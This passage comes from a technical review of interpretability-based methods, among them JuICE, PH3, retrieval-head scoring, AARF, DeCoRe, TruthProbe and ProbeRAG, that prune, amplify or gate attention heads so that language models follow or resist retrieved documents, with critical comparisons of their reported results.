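JuICE nearly doubled the accuracy of LLaMA3-8B, from 18.5% to 35.3%, but the one-sentence instruction reached 33.4% and CAD reached 34.7%. In Gemma, JuICE beat CAD by 1.5 points. It was far ahead of CAD only in LLaMA2-7B, where PH3 came within 1.3 points of JuICE. CAD did best in the three models in the appendix, beating JuICE by 11 to 24 points, and has a higher average than JuICE over all six models.

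On these results, an operator who wants a base model to follow retrieved passages has little reason to prefer JuICE, because CAD takes about as much computation and doesn't require a search for heads. Heads chosen on proverbs may transfer poorly to passages, which could partly explain the results. Li and colleagues didn't try selecting heads on NQ-Swap itself, which might have better shown what JuICE can do with documents.

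The study also reports no results on clean prompts for this direction, so it doesn't show how using JuICE all the time to make a model follow its documents would affect answers to questions that arrive without a document.

### Results when memory should win

JuICE is much more successful at making models ignore a false text. Li and colleagues selected the heads for this using facts about capitals, then tested them on all six kinds of fact. Without intervention, LLaMA3-8B gave the true answer on 11.0% of substitution conflicts and 0.4% of coherent ones. An instruction to ignore the text raised these figures to 70.1% and 3.7%, and PH3 raised them to 78.1% and 39.2%. JuICE raised them to 84.2% and 84.7%, about the same as the model's 84.5% on clean prompts with the edit in place. On Gemma, JuICE reached 75.3% and 73.4%, while PH3 reached 41.1% and 42.4%.

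The gains were smaller in other models. Phi-2 reached 53.4% and 50.2%, and in OLMo-7B, PH3 scored 78.4% on substitution conflicts, slightly above JuICE's 77.5%. JuICE lowered accuracy on clean prompts by at most 0.3 points in any model, as one might expect, since it rejects heads that hurt accuracy on such prompts.

Li and colleagues also tested JuICE on reworded prompts, choosing at random among several templates, such as one that adds "According to the textbook," before the claim. With these prompts, LLaMA3-8B with JuICE answered 70.8% of substitution conflicts and 70.7% of coherent ones correctly, about 14 points lower than with the original wording but still far above the untreated model, which got fewer than 2% right. This test covered only steering the model toward its memory.

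*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applies JuICE to conflicts between two answers that both come from training, with no document in the prompt. With 30 heads for each answer, its success rate on one of two datasets ranged from 83.9% in Qwen3-4B to 99.4% in OPT-2.7B. Filtering the heads improved JuICE in all four models on both datasets. This is some independent support for choosing heads carefully, though the experiments didn't test whether models follow documents.

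### Was the comparison with PH3 fair?

Li and colleagues ran PH3 themselves with 200 examples and also with four, the number JuICE uses. With four, PH3 did much worse in the context direction, averaging 37.1% in LLaMA2-7B against 51.9% with 200. Li and colleagues say PH3 needs the 200 samples to find heads, but Jin and colleagues had used theirs to choose k, the percentage of heads to prune.

The meaning of k raises a larger question. Li and colleagues write that they followed the original setting by tuning the "number of pruned heads" over the same six values, from 1 to 15. In LLaMA2-7B, with its 1,024 heads, the two readings differ widely:

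| Value of k | Heads pruned if k is a percentage | Heads pruned if k is a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 51 | 5 |
| 15 | 154 | 15 |

The setting that usually worked best on conflicts, k = 5, removes about 51 heads in this model. If Li and colleagues took k as a number of heads, they pruned at most 15 and never reached that setting. This could have made PH3 look weaker than it is, and could also have hidden some of the damage that heavier pruning does to clean prompts.

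The wording may just be loose, and the results don't settle the matter. In Phi-2, PH3 changed almost nothing, which too little pruning would explain. In LLaMA2-7B, it raised the share of true answers in substitution conflicts from 25.9% to 82.0%, only half a point below JuICE. For company headquarters, the share rose from 1.1% to 74.0%, although Li and colleagues conclude that heads found using capitals are not effective for that kind of fact. Their conclusion fits the coherent conflicts better, where PH3 reached only 12.1% on headquarters, compared with 73.6% for JuICE.

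Li and colleagues also left out the combination of PH3 with an instruction, which had done best in most of the original context tests. Removing more heads (a larger k) would not necessarily have helped PH3 on coherent conflicts, since in Gemma removing ten heads worked less well than removing three.

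## Amplifying the heads that copy from retrieved documents

PH3 and JuICE start from short prompts that conflict with a model's memory, and change the heads that pull the model away from them. Other researchers start from long texts and look for the heads that find the relevant passage and carry the answer to the output, hoping that strengthening these heads will make the model follow its documents. Someone who pastes pages of search results into a prompt depends on these heads even when the model has no memorized answer that competes with the documents.

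### Scoring heads by what they attend to

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "retrieval head". Wu and colleagues found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In one case, the needle was that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked that the models couldn't answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

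As the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The score is a simple fraction:

retrieval score = needle tokens credited to the head / all needle tokens

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They classified heads averaging above 0.1 as retrieval heads. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, about 3% to 6% of heads exceeded this threshold, and roughly half or more scored zero.

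They then masked (pruned) the heads. Masking the top 50, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had a much weaker effect. With only the strongest heads masked, the models still recovered parts of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, they made up fluent answers, such as going to the beach. Masking also lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in two comparisons. The answers the model gave from memory hardly changed.

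The retrieval score differs from PH3's context score because the needle test contains no conflict. The score also depends only on where a head attends, so it may select some wrong heads. A copy-suppressing head such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small would meet both conditions for credit while making the answer less likely. The masking results show that the top heads support retrieval as a group, but some of them could still hinder it.

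### Scoring heads by what they write

The retrieval score can also leave out useful heads. Suppose a passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and a character called Yuki, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the model's score for "Yuki". This doesn't count toward the head's retrieval score, because the word it attends to isn't the word the model writes.

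Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore measure the head's effect on the answer. Their method, LOCOS, splits a head's contribution to the answer's logit by source token, as in the toy sum where the word "Rome" supplied 1.2 of the Rome head's 1.5. The contribution from source token j, written φⱼ, is the attention weight on that token multiplied by how far the head's output for that token points towards the answer. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favours the answer, "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of only 0.08 but has a φ of 1.3. LOCOS picks the second head, whereas a ranking by attention would pick the first.

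The score compares the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens:

contrast = (sum of φ over the needle) − n / (N − n) × (sum of φ over all other tokens)

The fraction scales the second sum down to match a stretch of text as long as the needle. LOCOS averages the contrast over all correct answer tokens in the tests where the model's answer was roughly right. A head that raises the answer equally from every part of the text gets a score near zero.

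The appendix of *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* examines head 1 in layer 16 of Qwen3-8B. The 12 needle tokens added 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and an equally long stretch of the remaining text added 0.23, a contrast of about 4.5. If 0.23 is the scaled figure from the formula, the other 2,988 tokens together added about 57, far more than the needle. That total is suspiciously large for one head, so the numbers may be only illustrative. Still, they show that a head can score high because its support is concentrated in the needle, even if most of its support comes from other tokens.

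Gema, Alex and Minervini tested six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion. The questions came from NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few or no words. They replaced each head's query (the vector that determines what it attends to) with its average over 50 tests, which keeps the network closer to states that real prompts produce than setting the heads to zero would. They scored 800 new tests with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all heads intact.

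| How the researchers ranked the heads | ROUGE-L with the top 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same contrast, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random choice (range over all numbers of heads) | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Ablating five heads chosen by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.321, while ablating five chosen by the ordinary needle test left it at 0.406. In five of the six models, ablating 50 heads chosen by LOCOS brought the score close to zero.

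The second row of the table separates the two changes that LOCOS makes. Much of the improvement over the older score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, which needs only attention weights. Also accounting for what each head writes clearly helped in three models and made little difference in two. It made the selection worse in Gemma 3 27B, where ablating 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by LOCOS.

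LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them must lower that logit, which could make the test circular. To check this, Gema, Alex and Minervini ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from text outside the needle. Removing them had about as little effect as removing random heads.

The LOCOS heads contribute little when the models answer from memory. With these heads ablated, the models still named the countries of cities, answered popular trivia questions and did simple arithmetic about as well as before. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B did cut accuracy on two other long-text benchmarks. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. In the Gemma and OLMo models,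 however, the heads selected by Wu and colleagues' score mattered more for MuSiQue.

The ranking is less reliable for single heads. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma 3 12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching. A useful head's score can also drop when other parts of the text relate to the answer, which often happens with search results because several passages may discuss the same subject.

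### Why masking doesn't show that amplifying helps

*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of masking experiment to language-model agents that are given a written record of an earlier task to help with a new one. The record raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 45.5 to 70.9 on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and from 29.4 to 67.7 on ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. Hong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the part of the record needed for the next step. Masking the top 10 heads in Qwen-2.5-7B and the top 5 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the record's benefit in both models, while masking random heads had only a minor effect.

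Removing any part of a network may damage it, so the random heads are an important control. If masking the same number of random heads in the same way does less harm, the result is good evidence that the copying heads are necessary, at least as a group, for the model to use the text.

Amplifying these heads works only if their extra output is enough to correct a wrong answer. Masking can't test this, because removing the heads can only lose answers the model already gets right. Suppose the heads supply the correct answer's entire score of 3.0 and the best rival scores 2.0. Removing the heads loses the answer, and doubling their output doesn't change which answer wins, since the correct one was already ahead. If a memorized rival scores 7.0 instead, doubling the heads' contribution to 6.0 still leaves the correct answer behind.

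A head may also attend to the wrong place, and amplifying it then promotes the wrong word. In some of the failed tasks that Hong and colleagues describe, the heads skipped the relevant part of the record or attended to irrelevant parts. In others, they attended to the right part, but its wording was misleading. Using a fixed list of heads also raises a difficulty because the active retrieval heads change from token to token, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*.

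Hong and colleagues used their heads' attention pattern to decide which parts of the record a language model should rewrite, without amplifying the heads. They kept a rewrite only if the agent succeeded when it ran the task again. Qwen's score on ALFWorld rose further, from 70.9 to 81.3. The rerun may account for part of this gain, since it filters out bad rewrites no matter how the system chose what to rewrite.

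Direct evidence on amplification is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that scaling up a context head had little effect, while Zhang and colleagues reported large gains with PASTA, perhaps because they chose its heads by testing the edit itself.

### AARF: stronger copying heads and weaker MLPs

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where a chat model has an accurate, relevant document and still writes something the document contradicts or doesn't support. This problem is broader than knowledge conflicts, because the model may invent a detail when it has no memorized answer. The paper's remedy, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), multiplies the output of a few copying heads by a factor above 1 and the output of certain MLPs by a factor below 1.

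Sun and colleagues scaled the heads' output and left attention alone because the heads usually seemed to attend to the right text already. They took passages that LLaMA2-7B-Chat had got wrong and checked which part of the document its heads had attended to most. GPT-4o judged this to be the right part in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually finds the information and then loses it in later processing, perhaps because copy-suppressing heads suppress it. Amplifying the copying heads should help more in the cases where the heads attended to the right part than in the other 22.5%.

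AARF edits the model only when it detects a risk. For each new token it computes a warning score from two measurements:

warning score = a × (sum of MLP scores) − b × (sum of head scores)

The MLP score measures how much an MLP changes the model's prediction, by comparing the next-word probabilities just before and after it. The head score is the similarity between the new token's final vector and the average final vector of the document tokens the head attends to most. The warning score is therefore high when the MLPs change the prediction a lot and the output has little in common with what the heads read. When it exceeds a threshold, the software applies the two factors. Sun and colleagues used 5 for the heads and 0.2 for the MLPs on RAGTruth, a hand-labelled set of question answering, news summaries and texts written from data, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly, a smaller set.

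To see the strength of these factors, suppose that in the toy sum the MLPs rather than a head add 2.0 to "Paris", and a copying head adds 1.5 to "Rome":

| Edit | "Paris" | "Rome" | Share of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Head × 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 73% |
| MLPs × 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Both (Dolly factors) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |
| Both (RAGTruth factors) | 0.4 | 7.5 | 99.9% |

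Amplifying the heads and weakening the MLPs can each flip the answer, so Sun and colleagues' test of the two together can't show whether amplifying the heads had any effect. AARF also seems to edit the same heads and MLPs that their detector uses. On RAGTruth, those are 1 head and 10 MLPs in LLaMA2-7B, 2 heads and 17 MLPs in LLaMA2-13B, and 3 heads and 30 of the 32 MLPs in LLaMA3-8B. If so, AARF mostly weakens MLPs.

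The choice of copying heads raises another doubt. Sun and colleagues identify them from the weights, using a table of how much attending to each word raises or lowers the score of every word. In a copying head, each word mainly raises its own score, so the sum of the table's diagonal (the trace) is large and positive. But they describe ranking the heads by the absolute value of the trace. A head that strongly suppresses the words it attends to has a large negative trace and would rank just as high. If the software follows this description, AARF could amplify heads that Sun and colleagues suspect of causing the problem.

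The evidence that AARF works is also weak. GPT-4o compared answers from the normal and edited models in pairs and chose the more truthful one. Sun and colleagues say that AARF reduces unsupported statements "to a certain extent". The instructions to GPT-4o labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", so the comparison was not blind, and they discouraged ties. Sun and colleagues did not compare AARF with CAD or a prompt instruction.

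The evidence for the detector is stronger, since Sun and colleagues compared it with human labels. The version that scores single tokens had an AUC on RAGTruth of 0.73 in LLaMA2-7B, 0.82 in LLaMA2-13B and 0.75 in LLaMA3-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At these AUCs, the trigger will miss some errors and sometimes edit the model when its answer is sound.

### DeCoRe: subtracting a copy without retrieval heads

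Masking can improve a model's answers indirectly. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, run the model normally and again with its top retrieval heads masked, then push the prediction away from the masked version:

log-score = (1 + w) × log p(normal) − w × log p(masked)

Here p is the probability that each version of the model assigns to a possible next token, and w sets the strength of the correction. Like CAD, this is contrastive decoding, but the second run keeps the document and removes the heads that copy from it. Gema and colleagues choose which heads to remove using Wu and colleagues' retrieval score.

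In the toy sum, masking the Rome head in the second run leaves scores of 0 for "Rome" and 2.0 for "Paris". With w = 1, the combined scores are 3.0 for "Rome" and 2.0 for "Paris", which gives "Rome" a 73% share, the same as with CAD. But other heads can still read the document in the masked run. If they restore 1.0 of the lost 1.5, the combined score for "Rome" is only 2.0 and its share is 50%. CAD avoids this because its second run doesn't include the document.

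The main version of DeCoRe sets w for each token to the entropy of the normal prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty and is close to zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. In the toy sum it is about 0.66, and the share of "Rome" rises from 38% to 62%. If "Paris" starts at 6.0 instead of 2.0, the entropy is 0.06 and the share of "Rome" rises from 1.1% to 1.2%. The correction is therefore weakest where the model is most confident of the answer from its memory, which is a drawback for knowledge conflicts.

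The table compares the entropy version with CAD on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. Gema and colleagues ran CAD only where the prompt contained a separate passage.

| Test | 8B untreated | 8B CAD | 8B DeCoRe | 70B untreated | 70B CAD | 70B DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 74.2 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Natural Questions with a passage | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
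| MuSiQue with passages and written reasoning | 69.8 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 74.9 |
| XSum news summaries, factual consistency | 47.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| MemoTrap | 65.9 | – | 74.1 | 68.5 | – | 74.1 |
| IFEval, following formal instructions | 70.2 | – | 68.4 | 77.5 | – | 78.6 |

On NQ-Swap, the only test here in which a passage contradicts the facts, CAD gained 13.6 points in the smaller model and DeCoRe gained 5.5. In the larger model they gained 8.6 and 3.7. DeCoRe did slightly better than CAD where the passages were true, and it also works on prompts that have no passage to remove, such as MemoTrap's. DeCoRe's entropy setting did not hurt its NQ-Swap score overall, since a version with a fixed w reached only 64.4 in the smaller model.

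Gema and colleagues' untreated scores on NQ-Swap are far above those Li and colleagues found. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Gema and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model and accepted any reply that contained the right answer.

Gema and colleagues also varied how many heads they masked in the smaller model. Masking more heads raised scores on XSum and MemoTrap, as expected if the gains came simply from removing retrieval, since more masking should strengthen the contrast. On Natural Questions with a passage and on NQ-Swap, accuracy tended to fall instead, though it stayed above the untreated model's score. One possible reason is that lower-ranked heads also have other functions, so masking them makes the contrast start to favour words unrelated to the document.

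DeCoRe barely changed answers from memory. Without any document, the smaller model went from 26.6% to 26.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts.

### Training on the contrast

DeCoRe doubles the computation for every reply. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) use the masked copy only during training. Their method, RetMask, has the normal model and the masked copy answer the same ordinary chat requests, then trains the model to prefer its normal answers to the copy's. It does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The training changes the weights permanently, so an operator can't switch the change off for a single prompt, as they can with the other edits.

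RetMask raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68 on HELMET, a benchmark of seven kinds of long-text task. Training against a copy of the model with randomly masked heads raised it to 47.04, so the choice of heads accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.3 points. In Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the score from 44.73 to 45.62, while random masking did slightly better at 45.86. On the four shorter text lengths, though, RetMask beat random masking in Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5 points.

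Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models where a few heads do most of the retrieval, such as Llama 3.1. Most of Llama's improvement at 128,000 tokens came from summarizing, ranking passages, and writing text with citations. The score for writing with citations rose from 3.09 to only 5.25. On answering questions from retrieved passages, the task closest to an operator's, the score rose from 58.58 to 59.71. Random masking gave a score of 59.29 on that task, and training against a smaller model's answers, without masking any heads, gave 60.83.

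## Adjusting heads with trained gates and conflict detectors, 2025 and 2026

PH3 and JuICE edit only a chosen set of heads, and they apply the same edit to every prompt, whether or not it contains a conflict. Two later designs replace this fixed approach. TruthProbe gives every head in the model its own factor, so nobody has to choose a set. ProbeRAG runs a detector on the retrieved text and marks the statements that contradict the model's memory. Both rely on probes, small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal vectors.

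### How TruthProbe scores and scales every head

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) introduced TruthProbe in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They used HaluEval, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage, a correct answer and an invented one. In one example, the passage places a mountain in the Lake District National Park and the invented answer places it in the Yorkshire Dales. The researchers gave the model the passage, the question and one of the answers, and recorded every head's output at the last token of the answer. For each head, they then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that output, to tell correct answers from invented ones. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

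The Truth Score sets a factor, or gate, that multiplies the head's output:

gate = 1 + λ × normalized Truth Score

For HaluEval, normalizing means subtracting the average score of the heads in the same layer, and λ was 4.5 or 6. If a layer's heads average 0.70 and λ is 6, a head that scores 0.80 gets a gate of 1.6, and one that scores 0.60 gets 0.4. At the same λ, a head 0.17 below its layer's average would get a gate of about zero, which amounts to pruning, and a head further below would have its output reversed. Choi and colleagues nevertheless write that the method keeps all heads active.

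The researchers trained only the probes, computed the gate from the formula, and chose λ by trying several values. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains the gates. Each head gets an on/off switch that gradient descent adjusts according to the head's effect on the model's output, with a penalty for turning off many heads. The Truth Score does not account for that effect.

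The Truth Score also doesn't separate the two answers in a knowledge conflict. The correct answers in HaluEval agree with the passage and are generally true in the world, so a head that recalls facts from training could score as high as one that reads the passage.

### Gains on HaluEval, and what produced them

Choi's group computed the scores from 292 HaluEval examples and tested the gated models on the other 9,708. The models had to judge whether an answer was correct or invented, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy, recall (the share of answers in the "positive" class that the model labelled positive) and false alarms (answers in the other class that it also labelled positive). The false alarm figures are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that the classes are equally large, and they reproduce the published accuracies to within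 0.2 points. Each pair of numbers gives the percentages before and after gating.

| Model | Source of the Truth Scores | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 38.9 → 38.5 | 9 → 25 | 32 → 48 |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B | 38.9 → 48.5 | 9 → 69 | 32 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 → 35.0 | 42 → 57 | 87 → 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9 → 37.4 | 13 → 13 | 43 → 38 |
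| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.6 → 48.9 | 21 → 73 | 37 → 75 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 41.3 → 50.4 | 14 → 17 | 31 → 16 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six rows, but only InternLM3 ended above 50%, and only slightly. Vicuna-7B with LLaMA2-7B's scores, which gained the most, and Qwen3-8B both became much more likely to label any answer positive. After gating, Vicuna gave that label to 69% of the positive answers and 72% of the others, so it couldn't tell them apart. The accuracies before gating are also strange, since 28% on a two-way choice is worse than chance. Qwen2.5-7B may have reversed the labels, in which case part of the gain could come from how it uses them.

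The best result used 2,920 examples for the probes, ten times as many as before. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 26.9% to 58.9% on the remaining questions, and its recall (92%) was now clearly higher than its false-alarm rate (about 74%). This is the study's only real evidence that gating helped a text model distinguish supported answers from invented ones.

The tuning and test questions may also overlap. Choi and colleagues chose λ on a validation set of 20% of the full dataset. If the full dataset is HaluEval's 10,000 questions, most of the 2,000 validation questions must also be among the 9,708 test questions, because the probes used only 292.

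TruthProbe was not tested on a benchmark where the passage contradicts the model's memory, or compared with CAD, PH3 or a prompt instruction. It was compared only with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a vector to the outputs of selected heads. On TruthfulQA, whose questions come without any passage, LLaMA2-7B-Chat's truthfulness was 56.4% without either method, 57.6% with ITI, and 56.9% or 55.4% with TruthProbe, depending on which model the scores came from.

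### Do derived models keep the same heads?

Developers usually build chat models and image-reading models by training an existing language model further. Choi and colleagues computed Truth Scores for Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and image-reading models built on each, then correlated the scores head by head. The correlations were 0.77 to 0.98 when both models' probes used the same kind of data. When the data differed, they were 0.51 to 0.64 for Vicuna-7B and its descendants, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the unrelated Mistral-7B.

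The average difference between the attention weights of Vicuna-7B and those of its descendants was about 0.03, against 1.01 for Mistral-7B. Heads whose weights hardly change should keep producing similar outputs, which would explain their similar probe accuracies. The researchers add that the best heads are in the middle and late layers, which further training changes least. They report that 80% of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31, but those layers make up 69% of the model (22 of 32), so the concentration is slight.

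An operator could score the base model once and reuse the gates in its descendants. With Vicuna-7B's scores, the share of sentences mentioning an object that isn't in the picture fell from 23.0% to 17.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 13.4% to 11.2% in LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 21.6% and 12.6% using the models' own scores. In Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, the model's own scores did better than the base model's, at 7.8% against 12.2%. The tests used 500 images. Reusing the base model's scores also takes less computation, since running LLaVA-NeXT on the probe examples requires about 22 times as much as running Vicuna-7B.

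Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested on actual knowledge conflicts whether instruction-tuned models inherit important heads from their base models. They compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with their instruction-tuned versions. They used gradients to score how much each head moved the model between the context answer and the memory answer. The base and tuned models shared seven to nine of the ten heads that mattered most for each answer, while two random sets of ten would rarely share more than one.

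Removing heads also provided evidence that probes can't. Ablating the five strongest context heads together lowered the context usage rate by 31 to 83 points in the base models. Ablating five random heads from the same half of the network changed it by at most 3 points on average. The context heads also had a causal effect in the instruction-tuned models, but the drop was only 10 to 34 points.

One reason for the smaller drop is that the tuned models followed the prompt much less to begin with. On substitution conflicts, the context usage rate was 65% to 87% in the base models and 22% to 37% in the tuned ones. On coherent conflicts, it was between 88% and 100% in all six models. Pandere and colleagues conclude that pruning and steering methods developed on a base model should transfer to its tuned version. But they did not prune a tuned model using heads found in its base, and they gave the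 tuned models raw text without the chat format these models normally receive. The large change in behaviour also suggests that an operator would at least have to choose a new intervention strength.

### Does a high probe score mean that the head matters?

A probe shows that a head's output contains information, but the model might not use it, because later layers may ignore it or get the same information elsewhere. A head that suppresses copying could also have a high Truth Score if it suppresses supported and invented answers by different amounts. The gate would then strengthen a head that works against the document.

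Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the probe method that TruthProbe takes from ITI. They trained probes on all 1,024 heads of Alpaca-7B to tell truthful answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. Adding ITI's vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding the corresponding vectors to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which looks like strong support for the probes.

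But ITI computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes use, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as training edits for all the heads. They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five worked as well on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

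This weakens the reason for choosing heads by probe accuracy, though it doesn't refute TruthProbe. The choice of heads may matter more for gates, because a gate cannot write new content into a head's output as a trained edit can. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines more directly what the model uses. It splits activations into many separate features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that appeared in both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

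To show that the Truth Scores matter, Choi and colleagues replaced them with random numbers on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in an image. LLaVA-NeXT scored 87.7% untreated, 88.3% with TruthProbe and 87.1% with random gates. LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.9%, 86.7% and 86.1%. The random gates did worse in both models, but the comparison isn't fair because they ranged from 0 to 2. On POPE, TruthProbe rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses a λ of 0.2 or 0.3, so its gates lie between 1 and 1.3. The random gates disturbed the network much more, yet lowered accuracy by less than a point. Shuffling the real gates among the heads would have been a better test.

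### ProbeRAG: filter, detect, then answer

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, which its developers first released in October 2025 under the name CLEAR. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits the retrieved passages into sentences that each state one fact. A separate text-comparison model keeps the ten most similar to the question.
2. The unmodified language model reads each sentence, and a small three-layer classifier uses the resulting hidden state (the model's internal vector for the sentence) to predict whether the sentence conflicts with the model's memory. The software puts tags around the conflicting ones.
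3. A fine-tuned version of the language model reads the question and the tagged sentences and writes the answer.

The change to the heads therefore requires fine-tuning, unlike the edits in PH3 or JuICE. The developers trained each model on 13,500 examples from ConFiQA, a benchmark of passages with false facts inserted, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The training objective combines the usual one, predicting the right next token, with a penalty on low attention to tagged text:

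loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × average of (1 − attention weight on a tagged token)

The average covers each tagged token and every token from that point on, and λ is 0.1. The penalty applies to all the heads in the last layer, so there is no need to search for memory or context heads. In the developers' example, the attention weights on tagged text rose from 0.14–0.23 before training to 0.31–0.61 afterwards.

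The detector controls the tags but not the weights, so the fine-tuned model answers every question, even when the detector finds no conflict. An operator could send untagged prompts to the original model, but the developers did not test this.

### ProbeRAG's results

The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave exactly the answer the passage supports. The passages contain altered facts or reasoning that leads to an unusual conclusion, so the score measures both accuracy and faithfulness to the passage.

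| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one step | ConFiQA, several steps | ConFiQA, several conflicts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 53.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| Context-faithful prompt | 15.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 47.7 |
| CAD | 42.7 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 11.4 | 41.8 |
| ParamMute | 56.2 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 |
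| ProbeRAG without filtering | 48.4 | 87.5 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 45.0 |
| ProbeRAG without the detector | 47.6 | 86.4 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 44.1 |
| ProbeRAG without the attention penalty | 50.9 | 86.4 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 40.2 |

None of the baselines prunes attention heads. ParamMute is the most similar, but it suppresses MLPs. CANOE trains the model by reinforcement learning. CAD did worse than the unmodified model on every test, although Gema and colleagues had found that it added 13.6 points to an earlier 8B Llama's score on NQ-Swap. The developers used only one strength for CAD, which may not have suited these prompts.

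Most of the gain on ConFiQA comes from ordinary fine-tuning on similar questions. On the prompts with several conflicts, ProbeRAG raised the score by 65 points, and removing the attention penalty reduced that gain by only 7 points. FaithEval and SQuAD are better tests because they were not part of the training. The full system beat the untreated model by 11 points on FaithEval and 7 on SQuAD, but each of the three reduced versions did worse than the untreated model. Either the parts work only in combination, or fine-tuning on ConFiQA hurts performance on other datasets and the full system makes up for it.

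ProbeRAG's lead over other methods also varies by model. With Qwen3-8B, ProbeRAG scored 55.7% on SQuAD, below the 67.4% scored by AdaCAD, a variant of CAD that adjusts its own strength. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ProbeRAG scored 48.9% on FaithEval, below CANOE's 53.9%.

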